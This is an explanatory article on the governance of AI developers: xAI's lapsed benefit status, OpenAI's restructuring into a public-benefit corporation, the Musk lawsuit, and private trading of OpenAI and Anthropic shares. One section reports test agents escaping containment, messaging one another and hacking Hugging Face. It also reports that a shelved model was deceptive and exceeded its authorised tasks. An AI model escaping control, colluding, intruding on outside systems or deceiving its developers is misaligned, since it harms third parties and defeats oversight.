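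Outsiders did not notice that xAI's benefit corporation status had ended either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in its safety index. The change became widely known only that August, fifteen months after it happened. Charter amendments are public filings, but someone has to look for them, and a private company has no public shareholders who might do so. After the status ended, xAI no longer had a duty to publish a yearly report.

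By then xAI had already acquired another of Musk's companies, the social network X, in March 2025, and it later became a wholly owned subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX, according to *xAI (company)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Because xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, its directors had no statutory duty to consider how either deal would affect society. They might well have approved both anyway, since Musk was in charge on each side.

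xAI took the third route, in which owners amend the charter. The sale to SpaceX came afterwards, when there was no longer a legal mission to lose. The xAI case is also simpler than Allbirds, where shareholders received a proxy statement and the public could read the vote count. At xAI the same people could adopt a public purpose, drop it and go on using its name, and for more than a year nobody outside seems to have corrected them.

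### Other AI developers

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is also a public-benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies without that status. Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no public-benefit status of its own.

Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law course, describes "a quiet convergence" of the leading AI developers on the PBC form, with xAI alone as a standard corporation. He says the form determines who has authority over safety decisions but not what they decide. Fan and Nguyen, who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a law review article, want to leave less to founders. They propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Shareholders could not vote away this requirement, as they could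 xAI's benefit status.

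## OpenAI's change into a public-benefit corporation, 2019 to 2026

PBC status gave Anthropic and xAI a duty that ordinary corporations do not have, but at OpenAI it replaced a stricter duty. Until October 2025, a nonprofit ran OpenAI's business under a contract that put the mission ahead of profit and limited what investors could earn. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated over how much of the old arrangement would remain.

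### A nonprofit with a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", not "the private gain of any person", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of the restructuring published in April 2025. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

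As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, and it needed more money than donors were giving it. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the operating agreement (the contract that governed it) put the mission above the investors' interests. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, which the nonprofit kept for itself and could have decided never to sell.

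The agreement also capped investors' returns. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the cap as 100 times the investment, with the excess going to the nonprofit. That multiple applied to the first investors, and OpenAI has not disclosed all the later ones. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million:

- If the stake eventually earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.
- If it earned $1.6 billion, the investor would keep 100 × $10 million = $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $600 million.

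The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI had presented it as a way to make sure any outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity.

### Funding that depended on restructuring

Investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, but they could attach conditions to their money. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to Tufts University's Fletcher School, the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more traditional for-profit company, in which investors could own shares without a profit cap and possibly sit on the board. News reports at the time said OpenAI had two years to make the change.

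The next funding round was larger and gave OpenAI less time to restructure. On 1 April 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion, the largest sum OpenAI had ever raised. It said the total could fall by half, to $20 billion, if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025.

A control share would not have prevented this kind of pressure, because the investors did not need to outvote the nonprofit. They could wait for its directors to decide that the mission required the money. The directors might have been right, since a laboratory that cannot afford to train leading models has little influence over how others build AGI.

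OpenAI made much the same argument when it announced its plan in December 2024, saying it needed more capital than it had once imagined and that investors putting in so much wanted conventional shares. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Altman gave a separate reason for dropping the caps, telling employees in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

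### From separation to nonprofit control

Under the December 2024 plan, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. In January 2025, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's last valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking.

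*An Open Letter* argued that the plan confused OpenAI's business, which was building AGI, with its mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefited everyone, whoever built it. The signatories, who included former OpenAI employees, said that nonprofit control existed to keep market forces from overwhelming that mission. They argued that directors who gave up that control would therefore breach their duty to the public, however much money the nonprofit received in exchange.

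The critics addressed the two attorneys general because a charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California also had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its assets and did most of its work there. Both states reviewed the plan.

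On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Altman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps.

The critics replied a week later that control meant less than it sounded. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the operating agreement required those running the company to put the mission first, whereas PBC directors would have to do so only if the new charter required it. Otherwise, the statute would have them balance the mission against two other interests. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California about a separate petition by nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, said that petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

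The critics were right about the duty, and the final terms partly addressed their point. Delaware approved the charter of OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

### Who owns what

The Foundation received a 26% stake in the new company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of shares. Its 26% stake measures its claim on the company's value, although Fortune (2026) describes it as having ceded "74% control".

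Microsoft's stake was worth almost ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI was verified, whichever came first. But its wider rights to OpenAI's technology no longer excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could no longer use that exclusion to keep AGI off the market.

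The Foundation gave up the caps in return for its larger stake and a warrant. The warrant entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps totaled $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's earlier stake, which was reportedly about 2%. If OpenAI paid its owners $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would now get $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. The new terms become worse for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. It is therefore better off under them even if OpenAI is very successful, but not in the extreme case for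 which OpenAI designed the caps.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the warrant could also bias the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth.

### The charter and the agreements with the states

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained twenty concessions in exchange for not opposing the change. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news site, says that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wanted the safety mission to have "primacy" over the PBC's financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest text of the concessions and quotes parts of the PBC's charter.

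The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove directors, as can shareholders with two-thirds of their votes, but the charter bars shareholders from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share had one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the other votes. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove up to three directors a year, including for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

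The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- amending the charter article that states its mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for Class B shares, which it may issue in acquisitions
- changing the charter or bylaws, including by merger, in a way that particularly harms Class N.

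This covers the main gaps in the protection that Delaware law gives a control share by default.

The most unusual rule, set out in the charter, requires the PBC's board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The California agreement ties the rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which a charter can change how a board exercises its powers. For these decisions, the rule restores much of the priority the mission had under the old operating agreement. No Delaware court had ruled on it when the first decision on PBC directors' duties came out nine months later, and that case involved no such clause.

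It is unclear how far the rule extends because neither the California agreement nor OpenAI has fully defined "safety and security". The rule covers every decision by the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. It does not clearly cover lobbying, as Not For Private Gain notes, and a board could presumably treat pricing, hiring or the speed of research as ordinary business. In those areas, the directors only have to balance the mission against other interests.

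The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information it regularly receives. A contract between the two organisations gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Some of its authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

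The table compares the main terms with what Delaware's PBC statute and general corporate law require by default.

| Matter | Delaware's default for a PBC | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Directors balance three interests | Directors consider only the mission |
| Appointing directors | Shareholders elect them | The Foundation alone appoints them |
| Changing the public benefit | Board and a majority of the voting stock | The Foundation must also approve and tell California 21 days before it does |
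| Reporting on the mission | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year |
| Who can challenge the directors over the mission | Shareholders with enough stock | The attorneys general can also act, through the Foundation |

OpenAI also promised to publish and follow the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document one of the key concessions. But because the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company.

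Critics sometimes cite the mission statement on the nonprofit's tax form. Fortune found that the nonprofit had changed this statement six times in nine filings and had finally dropped every mention of safety. The changes may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but they do not alter the legal mission, which the California agreement takes from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

### Who can enforce the terms, and how they could change

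The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries. Under charity law, an attorney general could therefore sue them for failing to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or for allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Nobody has this power over an ordinary PBC. California can also take a breach of its agreement with the nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement binds the state and the nonprofit, so members of the public cannot sue under it.

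The Foundation could act as well. Its 26% stake is far above the 2% threshold for suing over the balancing duty.

But the Foundation's directors would mostly be suing themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* observed in 2025 that the two boards were virtually identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman. The agreements require the Foundation to have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on the PBC's board within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September, a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not named one. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and both run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

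The same overlap makes the terms easier to change than they look. Unlike shareholders at Allbirds, OpenAI's ordinary shareholders could not vote to remove the company's mission without the Foundation's agreement. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions has the same protection, since it is in the charter article on the public benefit. But the Foundation has these approval rights only while it holds its Class N shares, and the agreement with California lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares.

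The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material cut in the Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. It has no veto, so it would have to ask a court to stop the change.

The agreement has no end date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. That makes it harder to abandon than a promise on a website, but its value depends on the attorney general, an elected official who may have other concerns. Its opening clauses describe OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in California, and OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters there. A later attorney general might hesitate to fight a large local employer.

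Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He overstated the case, since the nonprofit's board had fired Altman in 2023. But Altman returned four days later, which shows why Weissman doubted the nonprofit's control.

Not For Private Gain argues more pointedly that if the Foundation's directors care mainly about the PBC, their power to choose its board protects them from the other shareholders, not the mission. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. The same shares can protect both the directors and the mission, and outsiders will learn which matters more to the Foundation only when it has to choose.

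### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in federal court in California in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that his donations had no conditions attached. The case might have resolved whether the nonprofit could lawfully turn its work into a business on this scale.

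WMOT (2026) reported that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether his allegations against OpenAI were true.

Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge indicated that his appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact. According to Fortune (2026), she said so much evidence supported the jury's answer that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

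The trial produced the best public evidence of how the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. He did not name the models, and the committee already had this authority before the recapitalisation, so the new terms may not be the reason for the delays. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring about the nonprofit's role. Asked about its staff, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

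### A hacking incident and a shelved model

The structure faced a harder test two months later, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on the platform's servers and copied private material.

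OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which by then had disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement.

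Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule on this evidence. The coalition is a committed critic of OpenAI, and the evidence does not quite support the charge, because the rule governs what directors consider and employees made these decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee was told about the earlier warnings. If it was not, the legal priority of safety made no difference, because nobody bound by it was asked to decide anything.

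The committee's lack of resources makes that plausible. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own. The PBC must lend the Foundation, free of charge, whatever people and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

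That summer, OpenAI paused part of its training and testing when its next model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in the company's internal rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

A month later, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

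OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product while its competitors kept releasing theirs is evidence of restraint, but no public evidence connects it to the company's legal form. The executive who explained the decision cited company standards and did not mention the Foundation, Kolter's committee or the duty to consider only the mission. An ordinary company might have done the same. Businesses will not pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and another escape so soon after July would have been disastrous for OpenAI. California also penalises developers that break their own published safety frameworks, whether or not they are PBCs.

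The legal structure could still have mattered indirectly. Executives who know that a committee can block a release may withdraw a weak model before it reaches the committee. OpenAI could show this by publishing the committee's part in the decision. Its agreement with the states requires it to report publicly on its mission every year, but does not require the report to cover individual releases.

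### Plans for a listing

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the Musk verdict, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's draft documents before the public sees them.

By the end of that month, Altman was considering delaying the IPO until he could get a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In September he gave a different explanation, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". When pressed about the date, he answered, "not 2026" (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Both motives could be genuine, but only the safety explanation makes the delay look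 like a sacrifice for the mission. OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026.

The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a stock market listing. OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public and keep Class N unlisted, and the Foundation would have to approve any new shares that weakened its hold on the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will both remain in force after a listing. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders could not easily tell if it changed, but the agreement entitles California's attorney general to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and a prompt copy of any material amendment to the contract.

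Because of the delay in listing, OpenAI's investors and employees can still sell their shares only in private, under the company's transfer restrictions. Garfinkle notes that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and that their chance to cash out looks distant.

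## Private sales of AI company shares, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, shareholders could sell only to buyers the companies approved, and staff usually had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. The table lists the main approved sales, plus one funding round to show how much the price changed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the February 2026 offer while Anthropic was still preparing it. The May figures come from Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a private-share trading platform.

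| Date | Sale | Company valuation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2024 | FTX's Anthropic stake | About $18 billion | $30 a share, about $1.3 billion in total |
| November 2024 | OpenAI tender offer to SoftBank | $157 billion | $210 a share, up to $1.5 billion; current and former staff with shares granted at least two years earlier |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic buyback | $61.5 billion | Current and former staff with two years' service; up to 20% of a holding and $2 million each |
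| October 2025 | OpenAI tender offer | $500 billion | $6.6 billion sold, of $10.3 billion authorised; staff who had held their shares for two years |
| February 2026 | Anthropic tender offer (planned) | At least $350 billion | Some employees |
| May 2026 | New Anthropic shares for investors | $965 billion | $589.01 a share, $41.29 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 buyback gave people some cash but left most of their wealth in the company. Employees with $10 million and $50 million of stock could each sell only $2 million. If the share price then rose tenfold, the first employee's remaining $8 million would become $80 million, but she would need another approved sale to spend any of it.

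### The forced sale of FTX's stake

The crypto exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022, and by early 2024 it owned about 8% of the company. FTX's administrators needed court approval to sell a stake that large, and in February 2024 the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware allowed them to sell the shares to repay creditors. Anthropic could influence who bought the shares, but it could not delay the sale until a buyer it liked appeared.

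CNBC reported that Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers but stayed out of the negotiations, and that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. The administrators sold about two-thirds of the stake in March for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Other buyers included the Ford Foundation, the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity. The remaining shares sold for about $452 million in a second round, in which the investment firm G Squared was the largest buyer.

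FTX's creditors received more than twice what the exchange had paid for its shares, but those shares would have been worth about $26 billion at the price investors paid in May 2026.

The shares carried no votes, so a hostile buyer could have bought the whole stake without gaining any say over the board. The founders' right of refusal only determined who would profit from Anthropic's growth. That might still matter to a company worried about enriching authoritarian governments, but Anthropic soon relaxed its policy on such investors. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's next funding round that September.

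The FTX sale also complicated Anthropic's later position on SPVs. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, notes that many SPVs apparently bought Anthropic stock through the bankruptcy. If so, they acquired their shares in a court-authorised sale that Anthropic had a chance to block.

### Robinhood's OpenAI tokens

At the end of June 2025, the brokerage Robinhood announced that it would give European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. These tokens are entries on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and are meant to track the value of a share. Sacra's *Legal Risks for Tokenized SPVs* explains that such platforms usually put private shares into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and sell tokenised claims on the SPV, so the buyers never appear on the private company's list of shareholders.

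OpenAI replied within days that the tokens were not OpenAI equity, that it was not involved in the offer and that it had not approved any transfer. Robinhood said the tokens gave customers indirect exposure through its interest in an SPV. These statements are compatible, because Robinhood could owe its customers a payment linked to OpenAI's value without making them OpenAI shareholders. The dispute was over whether the SPV had a valid claim to any shares, which customers had no practical way to check.

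The Bank of Lithuania, which supervises Robinhood's European business, asked for an explanation, according to Finance Magnates' *Linqto Founder Charged Over $450 Million Pre-IPO Scheme as Ex-CEO Pleads Guilty*. The questions led to no publicly known ruling that the tokens were invalid.

### The companies' warnings

On 16 July 2025, OpenAI published a general warning that nobody could transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so was void (OpenAI, 2025). Pledging shares as security for a loan also counted as a transfer. OpenAI said the offers it had seen included SPVs, tokens and forward contracts, and that these could lead to "the invalidation of the underlying equity".

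The threat to invalidate shares goes further than refusing to recognise a buyer. An employee whose sale is void still owns her shares, but she would lose them if OpenAI also invalidated them. OpenAI did not explain which clause would allow this. It acknowledged that not every offer was a problem, but said it would enforce its restrictions vigorously.

Anthropic first posted its warning on 11 February 2026 and expanded it in May. Anthropic (2026) says that its bylaws restrict both common and preferred stock, and that any transfer of the stock, or of any interest in it, is void without the board's approval. The company does not allow SPVs to acquire its stock, and it advises people to assume that any offer to invest in it, even indirectly, is invalid.

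The May version named eight firms, including the well-known trading platforms Forge and Hiive. Both told Axios that they handled only transfers the issuing company had approved (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026). Anthropic later removed Forge from the list, and eventually every other firm except Unicorns Exchange, but stressed that removal did not mean approval. It also softened its language. In the May text, as quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic wrote that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either "engaged in fraud" or offering something that might have no value. The later text omits fraud from that sentence.

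Buyers took the warning seriously. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) reports that one member of a chat group for family offices, which manage rich families' money, asked, "Are we screwed?" Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that Anthropic tokens sold by the platform PreStocks fell about 34% in a week, and OpenAI tokens fell about 39%.

In December 2024, Notice.co (2024), which sells data on private shares, was already telling customers that Anthropic did not permit direct transfers but that they could invest through SPVs or forward contracts. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, calls it common knowledge that SPVs were on Anthropic's own list of shareholders. A buyer defending such a holding in court would want to show that Anthropic knew about it and tolerated it, but the word "void"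 is meant to rule out that defence.

Some early holders may also have had a better argument because, as Axios points out, Delaware protects existing shares from later restrictions that their holders did not accept. Anyone checking whether a particular holding was valid would therefore need to know when the original owner got the shares and what that owner had signed.

Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, objected that the original sellers could end up with both the cash and the shares, while each later buyer tried to recover money from whoever sold to them (BeInCrypto, *Crypto Lawyer Warns Anthropic Stock Crackdown Risks Litigation*).

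Axios thought Anthropic was unlikely to enforce its transfer restrictions much, because lawsuits to remove some very small investors could have delayed its listing. Neither company is publicly known to have cancelled an SPV's shares or sued one over an unapproved purchase, which is consistent with that prediction.

### What the buyers owned

Demand was highest in the spring of 2026. In late April Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much stock they wanted in its next funding round. One person in the market told Garfinkle that investors might be trying to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of shares. That estimate is rough, and brokers offering the same block to the same clients could have inflated it. But several others in the business told her they had never seen such demand.

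Most of these people could not buy from Anthropic, so they bought interests in SPVs, and often in SPVs that owned interests in other SPVs. An investor two layers down has a contract with the lower SPV's manager and depends on that manager to have bought a real interest in the upper SPV, and on the upper SPV to have bought real shares. Garfinkle's source had seen several chains with more than four layers.

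The layers were expensive as well as risky. In one case the source described, the combined charges were a one-time fee of 20%, 2% a year, and more than 30% of any profit. Suppose an investor puts in $100,000 for five years, and the managers take both fixed fees at the start:

- The fees come to $20,000 plus 5 × $2,000, or $30,000, which leaves $70,000 for shares.
- If the shares double, they are worth $140,000, a profit of $40,000 on her investment.
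- The managers take 30% of that, or $12,000, and she gets $128,000.

The shares gained 100% and she gained 28%. If they had risen by less than 43%, she would have lost money.

Token holders were usually in an even weaker position. PreStocks' terms gave buyers economic exposure to Anthropic but no equity or shareholder rights, according to *Anthropic Voids Unauthorized Share Transfers, Triggering Bloodbath In Tokenized Markets*. Even if the platform held valid shares through an SPV, the buyers' only claim was against the platform.

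People in the trade disagreed about how much of this was dishonest. Venture360's *Anthropic Just Told the Secondary Market* calls it fraud to sell interests in a vehicle whose share purchase the company never approved. Clara Vydyanath, who has worked in private share sales since 2018, told Garfinkle she saw little fraud but "a lot of misrepresentation". Much depends on what the seller knew, since a broker three layers away from the stock may honestly believe that it exists.

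### Fraud cases and the listing

American authorities have prosecuted people who sold stakes in private companies, but for deceiving customers, not for breaking the companies' transfer rules.

The SEC (2026) sued Andrew Spaventa, a Long Island fund manager, on 14 August. It alleges that his sales agents cold-called thousands of people and raised more than $74 million from over 800, many of them retirees, after promising there were no hidden fees. Investors paid on average about 46% more than his companies had paid for the shares. *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Spaventa's side paid $32.62 to $41.53 a share for Anthropic and charged investors $58.50. Spaventa denies the allegations.

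Even at that price, if the shares existed, investors in the Anthropic fund could have made about ten times their money by May 2026. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the holdings of Spaventa's funds were stakes in other funds that claimed to own shares. Two of his funds had put money into StraightPath, a manager that the SEC accuses of selling more stock than it owned. StraightPath's principals received prison sentences of eight to eleven years in May 2026.

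The larger case concerns Linqto, an online platform that sold SPV units to more than 13,000 customers and went bankrupt in 2025. Stempel, a Reuters reporter, lists Anthropic among the companies whose shares Linqto offered. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. William Sarris* (2026) charges Linqto's founder with hiding markups with a median of about 60%. His successor as chief executive has pleaded guilty.

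The indictment also contains a rare example of a company using its consent right to protect buyers. In November 2024 an unnamed company whose shares were popular with Linqto's customers stopped approving transfers to Linqto and asked how it set its prices. Prosecutors say Linqto answered falsely. A few weeks later the company held a tender offer, and Sarris allegedly sold it more than $18 million of stock that Linqto had already assigned to customers' SPVs, without telling the customers. The company could vet the shareholder on its books but could not see whose money had paid for the shares, so its own tender offer helped take them away from customers.

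Finance Magnates reports that a judge approved Linqto's reorganisation plan in February 2026, and that the plan lets customers choose between an interest in a trust that will sell the assets and shares in a listed fund that will hold them.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 did not make an invalid purchase valid. An SPV that was properly recorded as a shareholder could sell or distribute its shares once any lock-up allowed it. An investor with a forward contract depended on the employee to deliver the shares. Someone whose SPV had bought nothing had a claim against whoever took the money. Two weeks after the listing, no public account showed how many people were in each position.

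Some buyers of tokenized Anthropic shares did not have their orders filled on the first day of trading. *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Binance Wallet users committed $500 million within hours to buy tokens at 5% above the $83 offering price. Minutes after trading began, the platform said it had not obtained enough shares, promised refunds and said it would distribute the available tokens for free. The stock had opened at $111.50, so a buyer whose order was filled at $87.15 would have been 28% ahead.

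### OpenAI's exit papers

When a company must approve every share sale, it also has power over the people who want to sell. OpenAI's staff learned in 2024 how extensive that power could be.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published details of the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees. To keep equity they had already earned, employees had to sign a release within sixty days, and some got only seven. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and they could not tell anyone that the promise existed. Piper also obtained the founding documents of the entity through which staff held their equity. These documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023, allowed OpenAI to cancel a former employee's vested units or exclude the person from tender offers.

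Exclusion from tender offers may have been the more useful threat, because OpenAI could carry it out without taking away any units. A former employee with 10,000 units valued at $210 each has $2.1 million on paper. If she cannot join a tender offer and the company will not approve a private buyer, she may have to wait years for a public listing before she can sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two earlier offers, OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million each and former employees only up to $2 million.

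Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance research, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned.

Altman responded on social media the day after Piper's first article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. His signature on the founding documents casts some doubt on his claim not to have known, although he may well have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In June it said current and former staff would have the same limits in future tender offers.

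Publicity, not a court order, led to these changes, and OpenAI kept its right to consent to sales. In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had also included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements by default, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

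The OpenAI episode is the clearest case of transfer restrictions working against a mission. OpenAI used its control over former employees' equity to keep them quiet, and former employees are among the few people who know whether a laboratory is keeping its safety promises.

### Giving shares away

A gift is also a transfer, so staff who wanted to donate shares needed the company's approval. Donating shares directly can give a charity much more than selling them and donating the cash. Suppose an employee's shares were almost worthless when she received them and are now worth $1 million. If she sells them first, she may owe about $238,000 in federal tax, leaving $762,000 for the charity. If she donates the shares themselves, the charity can receive the full $1 million.

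OpenAI's staff asked for years to be allowed to donate their equity. The Verge reported in late 2025 that the company had agreed to let current and former employees donate some of it.

Anthropic's first employees could pledge up to half of their equity to charity, and the company promised to add three shares for each one pledged. For later recruits, it reduced the match to one-to-one, on at most a quarter of their equity.

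Donations can weaken an employee's personal profit motive, since someone who has pledged half her stock gains only half as much from a higher price. But she may want a higher price even more than before if she thinks the charity will do a lot of good with the money. The charity also needs cash, which gives employees who donate another reason to want the company to go public.

### What the restrictions achieved

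The restrictions mostly kept unapproved buyers from becoming shareholders of record, and holders of SPV interests or tokens could not vote or demand company records. The restrictions also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a say in which large buyers could invest, as the Saudi exclusion shows.

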